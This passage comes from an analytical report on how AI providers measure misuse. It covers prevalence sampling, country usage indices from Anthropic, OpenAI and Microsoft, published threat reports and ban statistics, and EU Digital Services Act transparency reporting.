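| Sampling | Random, or heavier where violations are likely | Five groups of views, by risk score |
| Labelling | Human reviewers, with AI tools planned for reports after March 2026 | Human reviewers |
| Main exclusions | Private messages and some parts of the services | Spam |
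| Outside review | Ernst & Young, on figures for late 2021 | Arnold Barnett of MIT, in 2021 |

When violations are very rare, Meta gives only an upper limit. For example, it might report that at most 0.04% of views were of terrorist propaganda. Meta's *Prevalence* notes that small changes in such a limit may not reflect any real difference. AI providers could use the same format for their rarest categories of misuse.

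YouTube's rate was 0.18% in the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett's simulation suggests that a sample of 4,000 views would give a margin of about 0.1 percentage points for a single day, so most of the precision comes from averaging over the whole quarter. The rate can also rise when YouTube expands its rules to cover new kinds of content, according to Google's transparency page for YouTube.

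Changes in labelling can matter much more than these margins. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. If the content didn't change, reviewers had been missing about a third of the violations they would have caught under the new process.

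On Facebook, the prevalence of the same category fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta had said in March that its next reports would also use AI tools to measure prevalence, so some of the fall could come from the change in measurement. Meta's overview doesn't separate the two effects.

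The outside reviews were useful but narrow. Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had stated them fairly in all material respects. It had full access to the data and documents it needed and to dozens of employees, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*. The auditors checked whether Meta had calculated its metrics properly from its labels, but did not assess whether the labels were right. They gave no opinion on how Meta identified and labelled violating content, according to their letter in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022).

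Barnett's review, which Google paid for, called YouTube's approach "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". Barnett had no access to the underlying data or code and didn't evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human reviews. When YouTube launched the metric earlier that year, the NZ Herald objected that it depended on YouTube's own decisions about what broke the rules, and Barnett's review doesn't answer that objection. If YouTube became more lenient, the rate could fall with no change in what people watched.

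An auditor could check the company's labels by relabelling part of the sample without seeing the company's decisions. Because violations are rare, the auditor should take several hundred items that the company labelled as violations and many more that it labelled as harmless. Pinterest already sends a random part of its daily sample to human reviewers to check its language model's labels, although it keeps the prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential.

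## How is usage by region measured?

A prevalence figure for a whole service can hide large differences between countries. To find them, a provider has to work out which country each user or conversation comes from, and its records often conflict.

### Assigning use to a country

| Evidence | What it locates | Where it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet (IP) address | The point where a connection joins the internet | Virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another place; travel; some mobile networks |
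| Billing country | Whoever pays | Free accounts have none, and a company may pay for its foreign offices centrally |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number | People keep their numbers when they emigrate |
| Business customer's address | The customer's office | Its staff and users may live elsewhere |

Suppose a Dutch company builds a translation app on a model's API. The app runs on servers in Virginia, an Irish subsidiary pays the bill, and most of the users live in Brazil. The provider would place this use in the United States by IP address, in Ireland by billing address and in the Netherlands by business address, and none of these measures would show Brazil. If the company bought access through a reseller, the provider might record only the reseller's country.

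OpenAI and Anthropic use IP addresses to locate users for their public maps. OpenAI warns that its locations are approximate and may be wrong for VPNs, proxies and mobile networks. Anthropic leaves out conversations that its supplier of location data traces to a VPN or a hosting service. This filter removes some false locations, but it also removes people who use a VPN at home for privacy, so Anthropic's map will understate use in countries where VPNs are popular. Conversations through VPNs that the supplier doesn't recognise stay in the data under the wrong country.

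The provider also has to choose whether to count users, conversations, messages, revenue or tokens (the small pieces of text providers use to measure a model's work). In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. A country where many users are programmers could therefore have a much larger share of tokens than of conversations. Counting revenue would favour rich countries, because free users bring in none.

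### How Anthropic groups conversations

The Economic Index first covered countries in September 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used a random sample of one million conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans between August 4 and 11, 2025. It had no country data for the API.

Anthropic's staff study these conversations through an automated system called Clio, without reading them. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups those that are close together. Claude then describes each group and sorts the groups into broader ones. For example, "help write and improve cover letters for job applications" belongs to a larger group about job applications and CVs. Staff see the descriptions and the size of each group. Separately,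 Claude matches conversations to O\*NET, a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation.

The labels depend partly on the model that assigns them. When Appel and colleagues labelled the August sample with Claude Sonnet 4, 49% of conversations counted as automation, meaning the user hands over a task with little further involvement. The figure was 45% with the older Sonnet 3.7. A provider that changes its labelling model between reports can create a false trend, unless it runs both models on the same data, as Anthropic did here.

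To protect privacy, the system drops any country, or any combination of country and task, with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. The groups that Claude creates must have at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

These limits make sense for a study of ordinary work, but they would hide most misuse. India had about 69,000 conversations in the sample, so a kind of misuse found in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about seven times there and be dropped. At the same rate, it would appear about 21 times in the United States and might remain in the results, so a reader could wrongly conclude that it happened only there.

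### The usage index

A large country will usually have a large share of use, so Appel and colleagues adjust for population:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

Working age means 15 to 64. A country with 2% of use and 1% of the population scores 2.

| Country | Share of Claude use | Usage index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel | 1.1% | 7.00 |
| Singapore | 0.6% | 4.57 |
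| Australia | 1.9% | 4.10 |
| South Korea | 3.7% | 3.73 |
| United States | 21.6% | 3.62 |
| Germany | 2.6% | 1.84 |
| Indonesia | 1.9% | 0.36 |
| India | 7.2% | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.7% | 0.20 |

Australia and Indonesia had the same share of use, but Australia's score was eleven times as high because it has far fewer people.

The index is relative, so a country's score can fall while its use grows. If use in a country with a score of 2 rises by 50% while use worldwide doubles, its score drops to 1.5. Scores also depend on which countries are included. Judging by its figures, India has about 27% of the working-age population in the calculation, but less than a fifth of the world's. Anthropic apparently left out China and other countries where it doesn't offer Claude. Including China, which has almost no measured use, would raise every other country's score by roughly a quarter.

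Scores for small countries are less certain. Malta scored 2.83 from 283 conversations, and sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 3.2. This range includes the scores of Switzerland, Luxembourg, Canada and Estonia, so Malta's exact rank means little. The true uncertainty is larger, because several conversations may come from the same person.

Income explains much of the pattern. A country with 1% higher GDP per working-age person had about 0.7% higher use per person, so a country half as rich as another would typically have almost 40% less use.

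Appel and colleagues also suggest that countries with low scores concentrate on coding, which made up over half of use in India compared with about a third worldwide. Their chart gives little support for this as a general rule, because the usage index explained less than 1% of the variation across countries in the share of programming and mathematical tasks.

Within the United States, the District of Columbia scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78, well ahead of California's 2.13. These scores compare each state with the US average, so they can't be ranked alongside the country scores. Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of Utah's use might come from coordinated abuse, though their checks suggested it wasn't driving the results. They didn't publish the fraction. Utah would stay ahead of California unless abuse made up more than about 44% of Utah's conversations, so it probably does rank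 second, though its exact score is less reliable.

### What changed in 2026

The March 2026 edition covers a week in February. Anthropic (2026) reported that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of use adjusted for population, up from 45% in the previous edition. The adjustment weights countries by use per person, so Malta counts for more than India and the 48% is not a share of all conversations. Over the same period, usage became more even across US states, with the share of the ten highest-usage states falling from 40% to 38%. Anthropic estimated that states would reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years, up from its previous estimate of two to five.

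Some of the widening gap in usage between countries could come from what Anthropic counts. The geographic figures cover Claude.ai, but coding has been moving from there to Claude Code, a programming tool whose use appears in Anthropic's API data. If Indian programmers switch to Claude Code, India's measured use could fall even if they use Claude more.

A single week is also a poor basis for comparing countries. Coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The June 2026 edition partly solves this by sampling conversations every day. Its main text has no new ranking of countries, but it reports that use shifts from work to personal matters at weekends, most strongly in high-income countries. In its survey, people in high-income countries said AI could do a smaller share of their work,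 by about ten percentage points.

### Why OpenAI and Microsoft rank countries differently

OpenAI's first large usage study, published in September 2025, analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. The company now updates its figures regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by messages sent per person, based on data from accounts that individuals usually manage themselves. Microsoft estimates how many people use generative AI products from any company.

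| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it compares | Share of Claude conversations, adjusted for population | ChatGPT messages per person | Share of working-age people who use AI |
| Main data | Sampled Claude.ai conversations | Sampled messages from individual plans | Activity on Windows computers |
| Main gap | API use | Enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Phones, which it has to estimate |
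| Published result | A score for each country | A rank for each country | A percentage for each country |

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which sets out Microsoft's method, starts with this formula:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of population with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

If 40% of Microsoft users in a country use AI, half the population has a desktop device and the mobile factor is 1.3, the estimate is 40% × 50% × 1.3 = 26%. Further steps deal with outliers and with people who use both desktop and mobile devices. In a country with the same 40% usage rate but where only 10% of people have a desktop device, the first two terms give 4%, so the estimate depends heavily on what Microsoft assumes about phones.

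Microsoft also has too little data to make an estimate for some countries. It gives them their region's average, so several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Ranking those countries against each other would be meaningless.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks countries by the share of working-age people who used AI during the quarter. The United Arab Emirates came first, at 70.1%, and the United States came 21st, at 31.3%. The worldwide share was 17.8%. On Anthropic's index from August 2025, the United States ranked sixth and the Emirates was not in the top 20.

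These results can all be right. Suppose 60% of people in one country use AI and send ten messages a week each, while 30% of people in another use it and send 40 each. The first country has twice as many users per head, but the second sends twice as many messages per head. If all these people used ChatGPT, Microsoft's method would rank the first country higher and OpenAI's would rank the second higher. Anthropic's ranking also depends on how popular Claude is compared with its competitors, so a low score may mean only that people prefer another chatbot.

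The companies also disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) says the gap is closing and names Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica as the countries that climbed furthest in its second-quarter ranking. But a climb in rank doesn't show that a gap has closed, because a country could pass ten others by going from 1.0 to 1.2 messages per person while the leader goes from 20 to 25.

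OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that weekly users have grown fastest, relative to July 2023, in Africa and Asia and in countries with lower levels of development. Those places probably started from a low base. A region that grows tenfold from one million users adds far fewer people than one that grows fourfold from 50 million. The growth figures are good evidence that ChatGPT is spreading, but they don't contradict Anthropic's finding that Claude use has become slightly more concentrated. Microsoft's measure is the most suitable of the three for studying access to AI in general, provided a country has enough Windows data.

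### Bans by country

Anthropic's main transparency page gives only a worldwide total for its 11.4 million bans. Publishing a number for each country could easily mislead readers. The figures below are invented.

| Country | Bans in six months | Active accounts located there | Bans per 1,000 active accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100,000 | 10 million | 10 |
| B | 20,000 | 500,000 | 40 |
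| C, where the provider bars its service | 15,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 |

A has the most bans, but B has four times as many per account. This higher rate doesn't prove that people in B misuse the model more. The classifiers may make more mistakes in B's main language, or people elsewhere may be using accounts that appear to be in B.

The rate for C is absurd because bans and accounts were assigned to countries using different evidence. The provider identified 15,000 accounts as belonging to people in C after investigating them, but nearly all had appeared to be somewhere else while they were active. The provider may have banned many of these users only because they live in C. A useful table would separate bans for location from bans for harmful use and state whether "country" means where an account appeared to be or where the provider concluded it was.

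Anthropic's usage index can't show how misuse varies by region, because Appel and colleagues excluded conversations that the company's systems had flagged as possible violations. In threat reports, companies name the countries behind some malicious accounts, but they choose which cases to include.

### Use from unsupported countries

Anthropic uses its identity checks partly to enforce its regional limits. If an account seems to be operating from an unsupported country, such as China, Russia or Iran, its owner may have to pass a check to keep it, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic supports Ukraine except for the areas under Russian occupation, so enforcing its limits there requires locating accounts more precisely than by country.

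Low measured use in a barred country is weak evidence that few people there use the service. If 100,000 people in such a country used Claude through foreign connections, the provider would exclude the connections it recognised and assign the rest to other countries, so it would measure almost no use in the barred country.

Anthropic's reports on illicit distillation, in which other labs train their models on Claude's answers without permission, show how large hidden use can be. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report describes further campaigns by seven labs based in China and gives totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated, counting May to July as three full months.

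| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total was almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's. The periods differ too much in length to rank the labs by their totals.

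Counting accounts would understate the size of these campaigns. Alibaba's peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 exchanges per account.

Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the labs it accuses. Even if some are wrong, its maps can't be used to estimate how much people in China use Claude.

Moonshot's case also shows how hidden use can distort figures for other countries. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One customer whose requests reached Claude was analysing surveillance footage from Chengdu. A count based on IP addresses would probably assign such use to Singapore or Japan, although Moonshot and at least some of the customers were Chinese.

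The usage index, which ranks Singapore second, predates these campaigns. High use there isn't surprising, since Singapore is a rich country with many office workers. Hidden foreign use may have raised its score, but Anthropic's published data don't show by how much.

Microsoft's approach has an advantage here because it starts from activity on people's computers and doesn't depend on whether an AI company supports their country. But Our World in Data notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, which are among the places where an independent estimate would help most.

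### What regional data would be useful for

Usage data by language can help a provider find languages in which its safeguards work badly. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown their share by the largest percentage since July 2023.

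Suppose two countries each have one million users and 10,000 violations, but the classifiers catch 90% of violations in one country's language and 45% in the other's. If the provider bans one account for each violation it catches, it will ban 9,000 accounts in the first country and 4,500 in the second. The second country would then appear to have half as much misuse, only because the classifiers miss more of it there.

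Prevalence estimates for each language would reveal the problem, but they would require much more reading. A provider that reads 100,000 conversations for one estimate would have to read two million to get equally precise estimates for each of 20 languages. Planting the same test violations in each language and comparing how many the system catches would take less work. The provider should report the results by language as well as by country, since a weakness in Spanish would affect users from Mexico to Spain.

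Governments and development agencies could use regional figures to see where people lack access to AI. They would need the number of users as well as the amount of use, because a few thousand programmers who use AI heavily can raise a country's total even when almost nobody else there uses it. They would also need to know whether a provider bars the country, since cheaper internet access wouldn't solve that problem.

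Local regulators need to know how many people use a service in their country to calculate a rate from the complaints they receive. EU law requires some services to publish user numbers, but a regulator in Kenya or Peru may have only a usage rank or index, which doesn't give the number of accounts. Counts of bans, successful appeals and police referrals for the same country and period would let the regulator check whether its residents are treated differently from people elsewhere.

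Some of this data should arguably stay coarse, because detailed local figures could help a government that bars a service find the people who use it anyway, and very small counts could expose individuals. Neither risk is a good reason to withhold national figures for countries where a provider openly sells its service. The provider could publish broad bands, such as 100,000 to 200,000 active accounts, and combine the smallest countries into regional groups.

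## What do published threat reports add?

In a threat report, a provider describes malicious users it has found and removed. The report usually covers who they probably were, what they wanted, how they used the model and how much the model helped them.

Threat reports can describe activity that counts of enforcement actions leave out. One case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) would appear in a table of such actions as one ban. It began with a ChatGPT account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The status reports also pointed to a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

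### How companies choose and judge their cases

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had "disrupted and reported over 40 networks", according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its February 2026 report contains seven cases, and later reports each focus on one or two operations.

OpenAI gives different reasons for publishing different cases. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI thought their posts, which reached almost nobody, showed which arguments Chinese operators were testing against American data centres and technology policy. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank that ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. OpenAI singled out that case because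 the operation was so elaborate.

OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale. The scale starts at Category One, for activity that stays on one platform, and rises to Category Six as content spreads to more platforms and larger real audiences. For scams, OpenAI relies heavily on what the scammers typed. In one romance scam run from Cambodia, their messages suggested they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

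Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic chose "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found. It uses the Breakout Scale to assess influence operations. For cyberattacks, it tries to assess uplift, meaning how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, from the speed, scale and depth of their work. These assessments are informed guesses because nobody can observe the same attack without AI.

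Google's threat intelligence group published four reports on AI misuse in 2026. The February edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025 and presents its cases as early indicators and proofs of concept. It describes uplift qualitatively, as "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The May edition leads with the first attack on an unknown software flaw that Google believed someone had developed with AI. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September Google was describing a move from basic prompting to more autonomous use in live attacks. The November edition continues that theme, describing attackers who use frameworks in which several AI agents work together.

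Google's reports draw on more kinds of evidence than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The May edition uses data from Gemini, the group's own research, and investigations by Mandiant, Google's business that helps companies after a break-in. Mandiant can examine a victim's network, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mostly see how the attacker used their models. But a case in Google's reports may involve another company's model, so the number of cases doesn't measure misuse of Gemini.

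### What a single case can show

Two influence operations in Anthropic's September report show how much banned accounts can differ. In the first, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency, which apparently changed its political position to suit each client. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and slanted real news stories to produce others. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response from real people, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

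In the second case, a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station and to draft staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it. Claude refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the authorities would act against them.

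Anthropic describes removing one account in each case, so each case would add one to its ban total. Ranking the cases by number of articles would be misleading, because the advertising agency produced a huge amount of text that hardly anyone read.

Case studies can also connect activity on different services. Anthropic linked the radio operation to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group. OpenAI found signs that a campaign across Latin America was connected to the same organisation, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). In an earlier case, OpenAI used a report by Anthropic to work out that both companies had banned the same actor at different times, which neither could have learned from the other's ban totals.

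Outsiders can check some of a threat report's claims if it names the organizations involved. The Russian think tank called itself the International Burke Institute and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that some researchers on the site say it falsely claimed an affiliation with them. By contrast, OpenAI did not name any of the dozen or so outlets that published nearly 100 articles by fake journalists working for an Iranian operation, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account.

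Evidence about impact is usually weaker than evidence about method. A provider can see a user ask for a fake document, but it often learns what happened next only from the user. In the Latin American campaign, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators had a reason to exaggerate in these reports, but there was also outside evidence of impact, because some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

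### Why case studies can't give rates

Anthropic warns that its published cases "aren't typical misuse". Its September report contains nine influence operations. If the next one contains 18, the number of influence operations may not have doubled. Anthropic might instead have hired more investigators or found more cases worth writing about.

Choosing cases for their novelty also tends to make misuse look increasingly advanced. If a company always publishes the most advanced attacks it has seen and omits those that resemble earlier cases, each report will describe something more advanced than the last, even if 99% of misuse stays the same.

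Publication is the last of several stages at which cases drop out. First, somebody has to notice the activity. Anthropic found the radio operation after a tip from researchers who study the Wagner Group, so a similar operation in a country that no such group watches might have gone unnoticed. Investigators then need enough evidence to identify who was responsible. Finally, the company decides what to publish, and it may have interests of its own. OpenAI, which depends on new data centres, published a case about foreign criticism of them and rated the case in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. The case may well be accurate, but it isn't evidence that much of the criticism is foreign.

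Missing cases are just as hard to interpret. In the cyber part of its September report, Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and it points to their safeguards. The safeguards probably do deter many attackers, but the finding covers only what the investigators detected, so a skilled attacker who hid well would also be absent from the report.

### The study of 832 accounts

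*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is Anthropic's most systematic work on cyber misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what each user had done. Guru and colleagues then matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

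Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that writing malware was the most common use, found in 560 of the accounts (67.3%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means going deeper into a network after breaking in.

Some press reports turned the first figure into a claim that 67% of banned accounts had prepared cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* was more careful and quoted Anthropic's statement that the 832 accounts were "just a subset" of those it had banned. Anthropic chose them because it had enough detail to analyse their techniques.

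Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, which falls within the study's period, so the study's 832 accounts were fewer than one in 1,700 of the bans that year. The study shows only that Anthropic caught at least 560 malware writers in a year. If 67% of all banned accounts had written malware, it would have caught nearly a million in those six months.

The 67% may not apply to all accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, because the study only included accounts with enough detail. That selection favours persistent users, since someone banned after one suspicious request leaves much less to analyse than someone who worked for weeks before the ban. It could also raise the typical number of techniques per account, which was 16.

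Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added these instead of multiplying them so that a serious case with one part missing, such as working malware with no known victim, would still score highly. This makes sense for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

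The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. An invented example shows how large that effect could be:

| | First half | Second half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-risk accounts that exist | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other malicious accounts that exist | 9,000 | 9,000 |
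| Higher-risk accounts in the study | 100 | 250 |
| Other accounts in the study | 200 | 200 |
| Higher-risk share in the study | 33% | 56% |

Nothing about the attackers changes in this example. The investigators just get better at finding and documenting the most dangerous ones.

Some evidence suggests that detection doesn't explain all of the change. Guru and colleagues saw less phishing and more activity that follows a break-in, such as looking for accounts inside a network. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes Google findings that also point to more automation by both criminals and state-backed groups. Attackers are therefore probably using AI in more dangerous ways. But the evidence on phishing and break-ins comes from the same selected accounts, so the jump from 33% to 56% isn't a reliable measure of how fast this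 is happening.

### What would make cases comparable?

Shared categories would help most with describing methods. Anthropic uses MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and OpenAI sorted some activity into "LLM ATT&CK Framework" categories in its June 2025 report, so the two companies already use similar vocabulary. But ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that runs an attack from beginning to end. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 with only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to fill this gap.

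Companies would also need to agree on what counts as one case. OpenAI counts networks, Anthropic's cyber study counts accounts, and the September report mostly describes groups. If two companies ban the same group and give it different names, adding their totals would count it twice. A shared list of names, or a note of what other companies call the group, would mostly prevent this double counting.

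For severity, the Breakout Scale already allows some comparison of influence operations:

| Operation | Company | Main use of the model | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese posts about US data centres and tariffs | OpenAI | Short comments and images | One |
| Fake local news websites | Anthropic | Thousands of articles | Two |
| Russian think tank | OpenAI | Promotional posts | Three (lower end) |
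| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Scripts, posts and staff management | Four |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | OpenAI | Internal reports | Five |

Bot Mutiny notes that the Latin American campaign was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. Yet in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. The category measures how far the whole operation spread, including through work done without AI. Reading it as a measure of the model's contribution would overstate ChatGPT's role in this campaign, where it mostly helped with paperwork. Each case therefore needs a separate rating for how much the model helped.

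The scale also covers only what the public can see. OpenAI placed the public side of another influence operation at the low end of Category Two but had too little evidence to judge the operation's attempts to deceive people privately. OpenAI's February report has no comparable scale for scams, which OpenAI says are hard to compare because the evidence is fragmentary. Companies could at least separate confirmed losses from those that the scammers claimed.

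Even with better categories and ratings, a company would have to state how many cases it left out to show how representative the published ones are. It could report, for example, that it closed 300 investigations in six months, confirmed malicious activity in 180 and published 12. It could then break down the other 168 confirmed cases by type, severity and reason for omission, such as a police request, weak evidence about who was responsible, or similarity to an earlier case. OpenAI's figure of more than 40 networks doesn't show how many cases were left out, because it counts only networks that OpenAI both disrupted and reported.

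Some cases have to stay secret while the police investigate, and a detailed account could teach other attackers what to avoid. Neither is a good reason to withhold the number of unpublished cases, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from knowing there were 168.

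## What does the law require companies to report?

Companies choose which cases to include in their threat reports, but several laws now require them to report some information. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires regular public counts of content moderation actions. The EU's AI Act and newer laws in California and New York mostly require companies to tell a regulator about serious incidents. An older US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC. None of these laws requires a provider to publish how many accounts it bans worldwide or how common misuse is.

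### Which AI features fall under the DSA

EU lawmakers wrote the Digital Services Act (DSA) for services that carry, store or find other people's content, such as social networks and search engines. A chatbot generates most of its content, so the law fits some parts of ChatGPT or Claude much better than others.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid. Its web search lets people search "in principle, all websites", which is the law's test for a search engine. It stores what users give it, which makes it a hosting service. Users can also publish custom GPTs, their own versions of ChatGPT, for others to use. This makes ChatGPT resemble an online platform, the law's term for a hosting service that spreads users' content to the public.

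They also argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it answers from its training data alone, because it meets the same need for information. This is harder to accept, since the model isn't searching any website then. The AI Act passage they cite describes a chatbot that does search the web. This matters because, by the figure they use, ChatGPT searches the web for only 46% of queries.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in which services they cover in their transparency reports. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai and doesn't list them. If each company banned a user for writing malware in a private chat, OpenAI's figures could include the ban while Anthropic's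 left it out.

### Monthly users

Online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly EU users every six months, unless they are small companies. The European Commission can designate a service with 45 million or more of these users as "very large", which brings stricter rules.

OpenAI has published five such figures for ChatGPT search. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two, Euronews (2025) the third, Search Engine Journal (2026) the fourth, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* the latest.

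| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The figure grew more than 16-fold in two years, but ChatGPT's total audience may have grown much more slowly. The figure counts only people who used the search function, and ChatGPT often searches without the user asking it to. If OpenAI made the model search more often, the figure would rise even if ChatGPT gained no new users.

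Anthropic gives no number, stating only that its EU users were "well below" the threshold in the six months to October 31, 2025. That may be all the Commission needs to take no action on Claude for now. But the statement could describe a service with one million users or one with 20 million, so nobody can use it to turn a count of bans into a rate.

OpenAI's user figure is also a poor denominator. Its DSA report counts actions across ChatGPT, custom GPTs, the forum and Sora, but the figure of 185.6 million users covers only search. The actions can include bans of people who have never used search, so dividing actions by users would probably overstate the rate.

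### The common template

Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required all but the smallest online intermediaries to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. The reports' formats and categories varied widely at first, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, so the Commission required a common template from July 2025. The template is a spreadsheet that software can read, and the first reports using it were due at the end of February 2026.

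The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the template. Its main parts are:

- orders from national authorities to act against illegal content or to provide information
- notices of illegal content from users and from "trusted flaggers", organisations that regulators have approved for this purpose
- moderation on the company's own initiative, split by type of content, method of detection and restriction applied
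- users' complaints about decisions, and what happened to them
- the use of automation.

The law requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" for their automation, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. This may be the most valuable item on the list, because providers almost never voluntarily publish error rates for live systems.

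Companies that use a common template can still count different things. Maynard, who runs a database of these reports, found two ways to read "own-initiative" moderation. The figure can include all enforcement of a company's own terms, or only the violations that its systems found proactively, and the two can differ by orders of magnitude. In the second half of 2025, none of the very large platforms in the database used the narrow reading. Proactive or automated detection made up from 0% to about 99% of their totals, so a company that used the narrow reading could appear to moderate far less than its competitors.

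### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

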